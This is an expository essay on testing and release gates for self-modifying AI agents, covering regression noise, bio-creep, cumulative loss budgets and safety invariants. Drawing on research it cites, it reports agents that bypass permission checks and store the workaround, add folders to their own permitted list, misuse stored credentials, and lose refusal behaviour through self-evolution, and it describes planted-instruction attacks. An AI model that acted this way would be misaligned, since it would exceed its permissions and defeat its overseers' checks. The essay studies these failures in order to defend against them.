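Tayebati and colleagues use the strictest of the four criteria. A new rule must raise its target measure by at least 0.05 in one failed session, and no measure may fall by 0.05 or more in any replayed session, regardless of any gains.

The gate used replay to test 803 proposed rules, accepting 420 and rejecting 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 brought no improvement. The other 211 improved the failure they were written for but harmed a protected case, so a gate that tested only the repair would have accepted them. They made up about a third of the 631 rules that improved their target. In one case, the task-completion score fell by 0.60.

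The true number of harmful rules could be higher, since some of the 420 accepted rules may well have done damage that went undetected. The gate replayed at most two protected cases per round and did not select them for their similarity to the new rule. If a rule about refunds broke the agent's handling of seat changes, the gate would detect this only if one of the replayed cases involved a seat change.

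It could also be lower. This gate compares one new run with one recorded run, so a rule with no effect can appear to fix its target. It can also appear to do harm, because a measure becomes protected by scoring well in the recorded session, and lucky high scores tend to fall on a second run even if nothing has changed. A harmless rule subject to both errors would look just like one of the 211 rejections. With five sessions and four measures, the gate makes 20 comparisons. If each had a 3% chance of showing a fall of 0.05 through noise alone, a harmless rule would fail about 46% of the time. Running the incumbent on the same cases would show how many of these falls are noise.

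The experiment also does not isolate the gate's effect. Tayebati and colleagues compared their system with an agent that does not modify itself. The self-modifying agent had the higher task-completion score in all 16 pairs of runs, but only two of the differences were clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers did not run a version that adopted the agent's rules without testing them first, which they describe as the main missing comparison. Even that version would not have produced the same 211 rules, because each rule an agent keeps changes its later failures and the rules it writes in response.

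### Regressions that come from chance alone

Take 150 cases, each of which the agent passes 90% of the time, and run the incumbent and an identical candidate once each. On any one case, the incumbent passes and the candidate fails with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Over the whole suite this gives

$$150\times 0.09=13.5$$

apparent regressions on average, although nothing has changed. There will be about as many apparent repairs, so the total stays roughly level. As in the earlier example with 40 cases, a gate that allows no lost cases would almost always reject this candidate. The penalty of Yang and colleagues would also misfire if each version ran once, because the candidate would lose 10% of the solved cases on average and pay a penalty of 0.20.

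Real agents are noisy enough to show apparent regressions even when nothing has changed. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 in a simple harness on 500 coding tasks. It solved 76.2% of them at least once in five attempts but only 49.1% all five times, so 27% of the tasks gave mixed results. These figures imply that comparing two single runs of the same agent would show between 27 and 41 apparent regressions. The negative flips of Yan and colleagues don't have this noise, because a trained image classifier gives the same answer to the same image each time. An image that flips therefore stays misclassified for its owner until the next update.

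The gate could check apparent regressions by running the candidate ten more times on each of the 13 or 14 suspicious cases, and count a regression only if the candidate passes six or fewer of those runs. A case with an unchanged 90% pass rate has a 1.3% chance of failing this check, so the expected number of false regressions drops from 13.5 to about 0.2. This takes about 135 extra runs, compared with 1,500 for running the candidate ten times on the whole suite.

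This method reliably finds cases that the update has broken completely, but it often misses partial damage. If the pass rate on a case has dropped from 90% to 50%, the first runs flag it only 45% of the time, and the ten further runs then confirm it 83% of the time, so the overall chance of catching it is 37%. Important cases therefore need repeated runs from the start.

The total must also exclude the results of the confirming runs. If the gate reran the 13.5 apparent regressions once and replaced the old results, about 12 would pass. The lucky repairs would still count as passes because the gate didn't rerun them, so an unchanged agent would appear to have gained about 12 cases.

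A case needs more repeats to detect a smaller loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 20 to 50 runs for a regression test. If each run is scored only as a pass or a failure, 20 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to about 57%, and 50 runs give the same chance of detecting a fall to about 71%. The guide also sets a "flakiness budget" for each test, under which a pass rate of 85–95% is acceptable and a test with a pass rate of 40–60% needs a redesign.

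To get more information from each run, the guide recommends comparing the actions the two versions take at each step. Bhardwaj uses a similar method, which condenses each run's tool use and structure into a short list of numbers. In his experiments, this detected 86% of changes, while pass-or-fail results detected none. However, an update is supposed to change the agent's behaviour. Reviewers can use a difference in the steps to decide where to look, but the gate must still use outcomes to decide whether the change is a regression.

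### Should a gate tolerate any losses?

A zero-tolerance rule rejects every candidate that breaks a protected case. One reason for the rule is that improvements elsewhere may not help the people a regression harms. An employee whose mileage claims worked last month and fail this month doesn't benefit from better handling of foreign hotels. Yan and colleagues make the same point about photo software, where each new mistake on an old picture feels like a step backward. Other programs may also depend on the old behaviour. If the payroll system reads the agent's output, one change of format can stop every payment, however good the agent's decisions are. And a stored case usually represents many real ones, so one failed case in the suite may mean hundreds of failed claims a year.

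However, a zero-tolerance rule also blocks real improvements. It would have rejected the change from AlexNet to ResNet-152. The rule also becomes stricter whenever the company adds a protected case. Suppose a candidate repairs many claims but breaks 1% of those the incumbent handles. By the earlier calculation for a 1% defect, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 randomly chosen protected cases, but only a 5% chance of passing 300. If a team adds a case after every incident, eventually almost no candidate will pass.

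Zero tolerance for regressions also preserves accidental behaviour. If the incumbent happens to list the most expensive item first, and a grader compares the whole text with a stored answer, every later candidate must list items in that order. Perhaps nobody uses the order, but sometimes a colleague has built a spreadsheet that relies on it, and the company may discover this only after the order changes.

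Noise already justified limiting the strict rule to cases that the incumbent passes every time. These drawbacks justify limiting it further, to cases whose loss would do serious harm. For the rest, the company can confirm each loss and cap the share of solved cases that a candidate may lose. A cap also lets the company consider whom the losses affect. Four broken claims spread across the firm are an annoyance, but if all four come from the only employee who claims in Japanese yen, the agent no longer works for that person.

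### Severity, and old answers that were wrong

Counting regressions treats them all as equally serious. Suppose candidate A fixes nine exchange-rate errors of about €7 each but introduces four new errors, one of which pays a €900 hotel bill twice. It fixes more cases than it breaks, but it saves about €63 and loses at least €900. The gate can account for this by weighting each case by the cost of getting it wrong, multiplied by how often that kind of claim occurs.

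The company has to set the weights before it sees any results. Otherwise, someone who likes a candidate can choose weights that make it win. Weighting also lets enough small gains make up for a large loss. That is reasonable for errors that all cost money, but not for a leak of employees' bank details, which belongs under the safety constraints.

Sometimes the candidate "breaks" a case because the stored answer was wrong. Suppose the company took its expected outcomes from claims the incumbent had already settled, and nobody had noticed that the incumbent was paying for hotel minibars, which the travel policy excludes. A candidate that correctly deducts minibar charges then fails every such case, and a strict gate rejects it, leaving the error in place.

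Approval tests, which compare a program's output with a saved copy, have this problem too. A correct repair changes the output, so the test fails until someone replaces the copy. The C++ harness produced by the loop of Yang and colleagues includes advice to the coding agent that it may need to update such copies. That is good advice for a programmer, but in a gate it would let the agent hide any regression by saving its new answer as the correct one.

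Someone other than the proposer should therefore decide whether to change an expected outcome, preferably a person who knows the travel policy and cannot see which version gave which answer. That person should review a sample of the cases the candidate won as well as those it lost. Reviewing only the losses will correct the errors in the expected outcomes that count against the candidate and leave those that count in its favour. Both versions should then be compared again on the corrected cases, including all the other hotel bills with a minibar.

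## Small losses that add up over accepted updates

An agent can get steadily worse even if the gate makes no errors. Suppose the expense company accepts any update that lowers accuracy by at most one point, because it also wants updates that make the agent faster or its rules shorter. This tolerated loss is called the non-inferiority margin. An agent that starts with 80 correct claims in 100 can drop to 79, then to 78, and after twenty updates it may be down to 60. Every update met the rule because each was compared only with the version just before it.

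Statistical testing slows this decline but doesn't stop it. Suppose the gate tests both versions on 5,000 claims, they disagree on 8% of them, and a candidate passes only if the test rules out a one-point loss at the 5% level. A candidate that is half a point worse still passes about 35% of the time, and twenty such updates, once accepted, lower the score by ten points. Wu and colleagues avoid this by requiring a real gain at every step. However, their rule protects only the tested score, so other measures can still decline, and it excludes updates that are useful for other reasons.

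### Bio-creep in medical software

Medical statisticians call this problem bio-creep when it occurs in drug trials. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the latest approved one, the approved drugs can gradually get worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019; Wu and colleagues cite the 2021 version) studied whether the same would happen to medical prediction models. The US Food and Drug Administration had just proposed that manufacturers agree a testing procedure with it in advance and then release any update that passes, without a new review.

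Feng and colleagues judge a model by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A new model *f′* is an acceptable update to a model *f* if

$$m_k(f')\ge m_k(f)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every measure } k,\qquad m_j(f')>m_j(f)\ \text{ for at least one measure } j.$$

This is stricter than a plain margin because it requires a gain on at least one measure. But two acceptable updates in a row can make a model worse on both. With ε at 5 points, the first update might lower sensitivity by 2.5 points and raise specificity by 1.25, and the second might raise sensitivity by 1.25 points and lower specificity by 2.5. Both updates pass, and the model ends up 1.25 points lower on each measure.

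The researchers compared six policies.

| Policy | What a new model must show |
|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing |
| Reset | That it is acceptable compared with the latest approved model |
| Baseline | That it is acceptable compared with the original model |
| Bad Approval Count (BAC) | That it is acceptable compared with every model approved so far, under a shared error budget |
| Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios (BABR) | The same, but proven improvements enlarge the budget |
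| Fixed | No update ever passes |

Feng and colleagues define an approval as bad if the new model is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved model, so a slow decline counts as an error even when every step was acceptable. BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 over 15 time points. BABR limits the ratio of bad approvals to one plus the number of new benchmarks. A benchmark is an approved model that beats the previous benchmark on at least one measure and is no worse on the other. BABR counts benchmarks rather than approvals in this ratio because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching between two models that are each acceptable compared with the other. BABR also has a separate limit on models that become benchmarks by mistake.

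BAC compares a new model with previously approved models, from the oldest to the latest, and stops at the first failure. A bad model can be approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most the significance level of the test. BAC therefore doesn't need a stricter level for each comparison, even though it makes many.

The table gives average results over 50 simulated runs, with specificity before sensitivity. The number of models includes the original.

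| Policy | Slow decline: models approved | Slow decline: final result (%) | Rise and fall: models approved | Rise and fall: final result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1.0 | 78.7 / 78.8 | 1.0 | 69.7 / 69.7 |
| Reset | 9.9 | 71.9 / 71.5 | 3.7 | 80.1 / 80.1 |
| Baseline | 2.2 | 77.8 / 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.9 / 74.9 |
| BAC | 2.0 | 78.1 / 77.8 | 2.9 | 79.9 / 79.9 |
| BABR | 1.9 | 78.2 / 77.7 | 2.9 | 79.9 / 79.9 |

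In the slow decline, the proposals followed the alternating pattern described above, and Reset lost about 7 points on both measures. In the other simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then repeatedly got worse and better. Reset did best there, and Baseline did much worse than Reset, BAC or BABR. Baseline compared proposals with the original model, which was so weak that nearly any proposal was acceptable, and the system lost gains it had already made. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations.

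Their caution slows improvement when the proposals are good. In a short simulation where each proposal was 4 points better than the latest approved model on both measures, specificity averaged 75.3% over the run under BAC, 77.0% under Reset and 79.0% under Blind. All three ended at about 80%.

If a limit on bad approvals has to hold forever, later tests become too strict to approve much, as with Wu and colleagues' error budget. Statisticians call this alpha-death. An allowance of 0.2 shared equally over 200 tests leaves 0.1% for each, while sharing it over a window of 15 time points leaves a little over 1%. Feng and colleagues therefore use the window, so their guarantee covers only a limited period at a time. BABR can enlarge its budget by finding new benchmarks, but when models improved slowly it often found one or none within a window.

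The simulations assume a stable population of patients. When the researchers let the relative quality of the models vary over time, BAC approved models that looked better when tested but were worse on average. Specificity averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for a model that never changed. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), notes that the earlier method controls errors only if the data come from one unchanging distribution. That condition is hard to meet for an expense agent whose users adapt to its rules.

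### A rule against losing any solved task

A gate can try to prevent this kind of decline by checking individual cases and tolerating no losses. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessX*, describe a system with such a rule. In each round, a language model summarises the records of the agent's work, plans changes, writes up to four candidates and criticises them. A fixed program then makes the final decision. It checks that each candidate's paperwork is complete and its code runs, and rejects any candidate that fails a task the agent had solved before. The researchers call this last check the seesaw constraint.

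One self-modifying system was tested on τ³-Bench, where an agent handles customer service under a company's written policy. In the telecom part, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, each of five consecutive rounds added a reminder to the agent's instructions. The success rate rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. Before the sixth reminder, the critic model flagged that all five previous changes had been of the same type. It approved the change anyway because 41 of the 45 improvements predicted for the earlier reminders had occurred and the system had recorded no regressions. The success rate then fell 14 points to 80.7%.

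Chen and colleagues blame the way the system counts solved tasks. Each task gets two attempts and counts as solved if either succeeds. Suppose the agent's success rate on a task starts at 95% per attempt and drops by 5 points with each of five updates, to 70%. The chance that the task counts as solved falls only from 99.75% to 91%, so most of the decline doesn't show up in the count.

This explains how the agent could become fragile, but not how the sixth reminder passed. A 14-point fall in this measure means that solved tasks became unsolved, which the rule forbids. The check may have come too late, since the system's instructions to its planner mention a list of regressions compiled after a change goes into use. The system also has a noise threshold and ignores changes of up to 5% in the number of passes in one round.

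The decline was worse on GAIA with GPT-5.4 as the agent. The system started at 73.8%, never exceeded that score, and had fallen to 49.5% after 15 rounds. Sampling noise can't explain a drop of 24 points on 103 tasks. In a second run, the system could keep several versions of the harness and send each task to the version with the best record on similar tasks. That run ended at 87.4%, its highest score. This was a single comparison on the tasks the system used to design its changes, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller. *HarnessX* reports each run's best round in its main results, which hides any later decline. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, GPT-5.4 peaked at 63.6% and had fallen to 50.9% two rounds later.

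### When the number of rules grows

Tayebati and colleagues saw a smaller decline in one of the five configurations they tracked over time. They divided each run into quarters and compared the self-modifying agent with the unmodified one on the same tasks. On AppWorld with GPT-5.6-Luna, the self-modifying agent's advantage in task-completion score fell from +0.017 in the first quarter to +0.009, +0.006 and finally −0.016. Over the same period, the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and each had passed the gate.

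They propose two causes. One is context dilution, where the growing body of rules competes for the model's attention. The other is interference, where rules that each work well alone conflict when combined. Their data cannot separate the two, but an experiment that replaced the added rules with harmless text of the same length could. If the decline persisted, that would point to dilution.

The evidence for the decline itself is moderate. The downward trend has a *p*-value of 0.022, but even if none of the five configurations had a real trend, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing at least one this strong. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.6-Terra kept a positive advantage in all four quarters while its number of rules grew from 10 to 47. The other configuration with a downward trend was a run of ten Terminal-Bench tasks, where the number of rules stayed at seven.

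The system had a safeguard for this situation, which replayed every stored case under all the active rules and raised an alarm if any measure on any case fell by 0.05 or more. Tayebati and colleagues explain why it could not detect this decline. It covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong, while the decline appeared across all tasks. The total change was also only 0.033, so if it was spread evenly, no single case would have reached the threshold. And if dilution was the cause, replaying an old case may not bring in as much rule text as the agent retrieves in live work.

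### Remedies and their costs

Comparing each candidate with the original version as well as the latest limits the total loss. If the company allows a loss of two points against the original, an agent that started at 80 can't gradually fall to 60. But an agent that has climbed to 90 can still fall to 78, as the Baseline policy showed. A third comparison, with the best version so far, would prevent most of that. These comparisons require keeping the old versions working, which may be impossible once a provider withdraws the language model they used. Each added comparison also makes good updates fail more often. If an equally good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each of two comparisons, its chance of passing both may be as low as 60%.

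Another option is a cumulative loss budget. If $L_i$ is the lower confidence bound on the gain from accepted update *i*, and *B* is the total loss the company will tolerate, the gate stops accepting updates when the next one would break the condition

$$\sum_i \max(0,-L_i)\le B.$$

This budget runs out quickly because both uncertainty and real losses count against it. In the example with 5,000 claims, an update that scores the same as the incumbent has a lower bound of −0.66 points. A budget of 3 points would cover only four such updates, even if none of them did any harm.

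Comparing the current version directly with the starting one bounds the total loss much more tightly than adding up the bounds for each update. After twenty updates with no change in measured score, the separate bounds would allow a total loss of 13 points. If the first and last versions disagree on 20% of claims and score the same on a test of 5,000 claims, the bound on the total loss is about one point. However, this comparison can reveal a loss without showing which update caused it.

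The company can also retest all the accepted updates together. Based on Tayebati and colleagues' check, this test needs a fresh random sample of ordinary work, with the agent looking up its rules as it does in live use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 3.3 points, the company would need to run about 1,100 claims on both versions if the versions disagree on 20% of them.

Testing the agent with some rules removed can show which rules are worth keeping. Giving each run a random half of the rules lets every run provide evidence about all of them. This is more efficient than deleting one rule at a time and rerunning the suite, which would take 70 comparisons for 70 rules, plus another 2,415 to check for conflicts between pairs. With 5,000 runs and a success rate of about 80%, the random method would measure each rule's effect with a standard error of roughly 1.1 points. However, a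 rule's effect when half of the other rules are missing may differ from its effect in the full agent. A rule for a rare kind of claim will also look useless if the suite has no such claims, and so will a safeguard that duplicates another, as *Masked Erosion* warned.

Finally, the company can periodically consolidate many of the rules into a shorter set. In the telecom run of Chen and colleagues, the agent recovered to 99.1% within two rounds after the system replaced the conflicting reminders with a structural change. But consolidation is itself a large update, and it may drop an exception that an earlier rule existed to handle. It needs a full test against both the latest version and an older one. It also makes it harder to trace a rule back to the failure that prompted it.

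This work would fit naturally into a scheduled human review. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a full analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between.

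## Safety constraints that an update must leave unchanged

Some of the expense agent's limits should hold no matter how much time or money an update would save. The agent may not pay a claim above €500 before a manager approves it, send one employee's bank details to another, or widen its own permissions. An update must leave such limits unchanged. This can mean that the text of a rule stays the same or that the agent's behaviour does, and checking only one can miss damage to the other.

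### Three meanings of "unchanged"

A gate can check that the update has not edited the rules, permissions or safety code, which takes only a comparison of files. It can also compare the candidate's behaviour with the incumbent's. If *v* is the share of safety cases in which a version breaks a constraint, the candidate passes this check when

$$v(\text{candidate})\le v(\text{incumbent}).$$

Or it can require that *v*(candidate) ≤ *L*, where *L* is an absolute limit that doesn't depend on the incumbent. The table shows the results of these checks for four possible updates, with *L* = 1%.

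| Update | *v* before and after | Rules unedited? | No worse than the incumbent? | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new memory notes that managers always approve conference hotels | 0.2%, 6% | Yes | No | No |
| A faster receipt reader replaces the old one | 3%, 3% | Yes | Yes | No |
| A new routine handles urgent travel | 0.2%, 0.8% | Yes | No | Yes |
| An edit merges two overlapping approval rules | 0.2%, 0.2% | No | Yes | Yes |

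The conference-hotel memory leads the agent to break the policy without changing the policy file. *Masked Erosion* reports a similar case, in which GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, improved an agent for task success alone. The agent's notes held login details for several apps, and in some test tasks these belonged to another user. All three final harnesses kept the rules on credentials word for word, but in two of them GEPA had turned the notes template into an instruction to log in with the stored details. The model used during the optimisation, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, caused no harm with these harnesses. With the weaker Qwen3-30B, the two harnesses misused credentials in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none in 80 for the original. These are small counts from three optimisation runs, so they show only that this can happen.

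The rule-merging edit may have removed a backup safeguard, even though its behaviour looks harmless. In another run of the same study, a gate accepted three deletions of overlapping safeguards. Credential misuse then stayed at 2.5% under DeepSeek and at or below 5% under two stronger models, but reached 57.5% under Qwen3-30B. A company that moves its agent to a cheaper model therefore has to rerun the safety cases, even if the harness is unchanged.

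To protect backup safeguards, the gate can test each candidate several more times, removing a different safeguard each time, and accept it only if misuse stays low in every test. None of six runs with this rule ended with misuse above the researchers' 5% threshold, compared with five of six under greedy acceptance. In a second test environment, where the safeguards slowed the agent down, the rule lowered task success by 35 percentage points. Freezing the safety text is simpler and worked well in four runs, although one final harness gained a tip outside the frozen text that discouraged extra account checks.

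### What happens to safety when agents modify themselves

A gate that scores only task success may favour unsafe updates. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that bypasses a permission check, scores well, and saves the workaround as a reusable skill. The agent can then repeat in later tasks what would otherwise have been a single error.

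In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured such effects in systems built to improve performance. They looked for harmful drift, which they call misevolution, in four parts of the agent.

The Absolute-Zero models invent coding problems and update their weights by training on their own attempts. All of them became less safe on standard tests, although their training data contained nothing openly harmful. When researchers repeated the training and tested safety every 10 steps for 200 steps, it declined gradually. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on its failures, became less safe in most risk categories of RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents. It stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding phishing sites.

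A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on software repairs and saved the strategies it had learned to memory. With those notes in its prompt, it agreed to write malicious code far more often. In a separate customer service simulation, safety was stable for more than 50 rounds, then collapsed after the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A gate that tests only large updates would miss this kind of damage, because a single memory entry can cause it.

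In each of 25 cases, a harmless task gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and a later task made careless use of that tool dangerous. For example, one tool unpacked archives, and the archive in the later task could contain a path to a system file. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. This shows that the tools are risky, but comparing behavior before and after an update would give stronger evidence of a decline in safety.

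An optimiser spent 20 rounds rearranging a model's workflow for solving coding tasks. The best workflow produced three answers and combined them. For a harmful request, the combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which was also the most harmful.

The table gives the results for memory and workflow on requests for malicious code. In both cases, the attempted fix was an added instruction.

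| Part | Measure | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Neither fix restored the original level, and neither did a round of safety training for one Absolute-Zero model. But these systems chose their changes by performance, so the results provide little evidence about how well a gate with safety cases would have worked.

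Work from 2026 mostly reports similar results. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, but attacks on them soon succeeded more often, and no model returned to its initial level of safety.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compares personal assistants that revise their own instructions, memory or tools with assistants that do not. The self-modifying assistants failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the others failed none, partly because the researchers searched for tests that only the self-modifying assistant would fail. Across all 3,435 tests tried in that search, the self-modifying assistants failed 32% and the others failed 24%. In 242 of those tests, only the unmodified assistant failed. The wider count is fairer, though it still comes from tests written to provoke failures. Changes to tools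 did the most harm. For instance, one tool removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added an attacker. In its example, a user asks a coding agent for a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and has the agent save it as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard scripts, and the agent includes the one that leaks the files. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, all using the same language model. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a later session of harmless requests.

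The other six did not, so an unsafe lesson does not always lead to unsafe behaviour. *Masked Erosion* also reports that in three further environments, strong models avoided the harms being tested for. A company therefore has to test whether its agent has become less safe, because it can't assume either outcome.

### Safety-boundary cases in pairs

A system can pass a test suite of forbidden requests by refusing everything. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) defines soundness and transparency for programs that allow or block an agent's actions. Such a program is sound if nothing it lets through breaks the policy, and transparent if it never blocks or alters actions that obey the policy. A program that blocks everything is sound but not transparent, so requiring both properties rules it out.

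To test an agent for both properties, the company can write its safety-boundary cases in pairs that differ in one decisive fact.

| What differs | Just permitted | Just forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the approval | The approval system shows the manager's consent to a €700 claim | The employee writes that the manager has consented |
| Recipient | An employee asks for her own bank details | A colleague with the same surname asks for them |
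| Number of purchases | Two €300 dinners on separate trips | One €600 dinner split into two claims |
| Ownership | An employee asks to withdraw his own claim | He asks to withdraw a colleague's |

The agent passes a pair only if it handles both cases correctly. If it refuses everything, it gets half of the cases right but passes no pairs. If it ignores the decisive fact and approves each request with probability *q*, it passes a pair with probability

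$$q(1-q),$$

which is never more than 25%. Everything else in the two cases should match, including length and tone. Otherwise the agent may pass by reacting to suspicious wording. The forbidden case also needs a safe way to finish the job, such as sending the claim to the manager. Das and colleagues require this of every safety test, so that a failure can't be blamed on an impossible task.

In eight of Mao and colleagues' 25 task sequences, the harmful and harmless tasks use the same kind of automation and differ only in which data it covers or what it may do. An update that turns one success into a general rule can easily lose this distinction. If an update concerns hotel bills, the test suite therefore also needs pairs of harmful and harmless tasks about hotel bills.

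The forbidden test cases should also vary in wording. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) tested an agent that could edit its own configuration, with a prompt that forbade changes to six protected settings. When the prompt named the settings, GPT-5.6-Luna changed none of them in 36 requests that used those names, but it changed them in 10 of 36 requests that described only a goal, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi. When the prompt instead described the forbidden effects, the model made forbidden changes in 19 of 36 requests that named the setting and in none of the 36 that described a goal. A test suite that used the same wording as the rule would have found no violations under either prompt.

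A safety improvement is hard to interpret when the test includes no cases the system should accept. Shao and colleagues offered agents 371 copies of popular software projects with malicious code hidden inside. The best model refused only 7% of them, but 69% when instructed to assess safety first. Since every copy was malicious, the result can't show whether the agent had also begun to refuse harmless projects.

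### Limits that software can enforce

Software can check some constraints directly, so the company does not have to rely on sampled behaviour for them. If the payment system accepts a claim above €500 only with an approval made under a manager's login, and the agent has no such login, no change to the agent's prompt or memory will let it approve such a claim. Permission lists, required approvals and blocked actions all work this way. These constraints are invariants, meaning conditions that must hold in every version of a system.

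Hossain and Mahmud added a check to the tool that saves an agent's configuration changes, so that it refuses changes to protected settings. They did this after a user asked an agent to create a file in a folder where it had no permission to write. The agent added the folder to its own list of permitted locations and then created the file. Without any protection, GPT-5.6-Luna saved a forbidden change in 25 of 72 cases. With the check, two models tried to save one in 65 of 167 cases and never succeeded.

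Those 65 attempts matter because a safeguard also shows zero failures when nothing challenges it. In another of the researchers' tests, six hostile web pages caused no harmful action, but the models had never attempted one, so the test could not show whether the safeguard worked. Counting attempts also helps compare two versions of an agent. If the candidate tries to pay without approval twice as often as the incumbent, it is less safe, even if the payment system blocks every attempt.

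The guarantee covers only the route the software controls. An agent with command-line access could bypass Hossain and Mahmud's check by rewriting the configuration file directly. The expense agent's approval limit also has a gap, because two €300 claims for one dinner pass a check on single payments. Software can require a manager's approval, but it can't easily tell whether the agent described the claim to the manager honestly. The company still needs safety cases for such behaviour.

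### A worked case: falsifiable release gates

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies invariants to a whole agent system called Antahkarana. Before building a new capability, the developer writes automatic tests that could disprove its safety claim. The capability ships only if it passes them, and every later version must also pass all the earlier tests. An early abstract of the paper refers to seven gates, but the revised text describes six, numbered G7 to G12.

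| Gate | Claim | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | Operators can reconstruct any past decision and roll back within a second | Replay and rollback worked |
| G8 | Instructions planted by an attacker never cause a real action | 432 of 432 attacks blocked |
| G9 | Learning from feedback improves detection and never loosens the limits | Missed detections fell from 50–67% to 0, with no false alarms |
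| G10 | A supervisor can stop any agent within one time step | No actions after a stop |
| G11 | Customers' data stay separate, and altered records show up | Access across customers failed; the check located the altered record |
| G12 | No action bypasses the control layer | No bypass in 291 states of a simplified model |

An update must leave six rules unchanged. All actions must pass through one control layer, which issues a single-use token for each. The system may tighten its own policy, but only a person may loosen it. The system must log every decision, and its control layer must work with digital fingerprints of content rather than the content itself. Unused features must add no runtime overhead, and tests must be written before features. The rules on passing actions through the control layer and on changing policy limit self-modification the most.

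The best evidence concerns G12. A program lists every state that the simplified model can reach and confirms that no action happens without a valid token or after a stop, and that no token works twice. Soni also runs the program on three deliberately broken models, and it finds the fault in each. This is a useful test because it shows that the program can detect faults. But the model leaves out the learned component that scores how risky an action is, so the proof doesn't cover actions that the control layer approves by mistake.

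Soni reports that the original invariants held through six later releases, while the suite grew from 122 tests to 563. But the paper describes an exhaustive check for only three of the properties, and the numbers it gives them don't match its list of standing invariants. Soni also calls the results self-graded. Two outside tests, a trial in live use with thresholds fixed beforehand and an open challenge to attackers, were planned but not complete. Others can rerun the published tests with one command to confirm that they pass, but this doesn't show that they are the right tests.

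*Bounded Loops* (2026) shows how much the choice of tests matters. Its gates, which check an agent's finished work, accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged samples, but they accepted 14 of 60 samples with a new type of damage.

### What a clean pass proves

Under a zero-violation rule, the gate rejects a candidate that breaks a constraint even once in the safety tests. If 300 independent runs produce no violation, the true violation rate could still be almost 1% under the 3/*n* bound. *Masked Erosion* gives a similar figure for new harm, meaning cases where the candidate does damage and the incumbent doesn't. If the rate of new harm is 0.8%, the gate needs about 200 paired runs for an 80% chance of seeing at least one case.

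A clean pass is weaker evidence of safety if the proposer can keep trying. A candidate that breaks a constraint in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 runs without a violation. If the proposer submits 20 slightly reworded copies, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 63%. The gate should count these copies as repeated attempts and keep the evidence from earlier failures.

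A single violation in 300 runs puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 1.6%, but it doesn't show whether the system fails rarely on any claim or always on one type of claim. Someone should first read the record to check whether the grader was wrong. If the violation was real, the gate can run that case and close variants many more times on both versions. Clean reruns may clear a candidate after an ordinary regression. After a safety violation, they can only help estimate how often the behaviour happens, because the violation has already shown that it is possible.

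If the reruns show that the incumbent does the same thing equally often, rejecting the candidate would protect nobody, because the same fault would stay in service. In that case, the company should block the action in software or take that task away from the agent until the fault is fixed.

### Should safety have a margin?

A non-inferiority margin on safety would let the gate accept a candidate that might break constraints slightly more often than the current version. The argument for a margin is that the gate would reject fewer equally safe candidates. Suppose both versions break a constraint in 1% of runs. If the gate requires proof, at the 5% level, that the candidate is no worse at all, it will reject the candidate 95% of the time. With a margin of half a percentage point and about 4,900 runs of each version, it will accept the candidate 80% of the time.

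Some gates set no margin and accept any candidate whose safety results are not statistically significantly worse. This rule can be more lenient than a margin because small test suites often miss real increases in violations. With 50 runs of each version, a rise in the violation rate from 1% to 5% would go undetected more than 90% of the time.

The argument against allowing a margin is that it means accepting harm in advance. On 50,000 boundary claims a year, half a percentage point is 250 more violations, and the people whose bank details leak did not agree to the tradeoff. The next update could use the same margin, so the violations could add up, as losses in accuracy do. Attackers make this worse because they repeat whatever request works, so a failure that is rare in tests may become common in use.

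Published thresholds vary widely. *Masked Erosion* counts a harness as protected if it causes harm in at most 5% of trap tasks. That limit works in an experiment, but few companies would accept an agent that misused a colleague's login in one of every 20 such tasks. Soni allows no unattended loosening of the policy, which is possible because software can compare two policies exactly.

It seems reasonable to allow a margin only for minor breaches that the company has to measure by sampling, and to combine it with an absolute limit that stays the same across updates. For severe harm, one confirmed violation should be enough to reject the candidate. A candidate that shows no violations in testing could still fail in rare cases, so the company should also use software to block the most dangerous actions.

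### When the update changes the constraint itself

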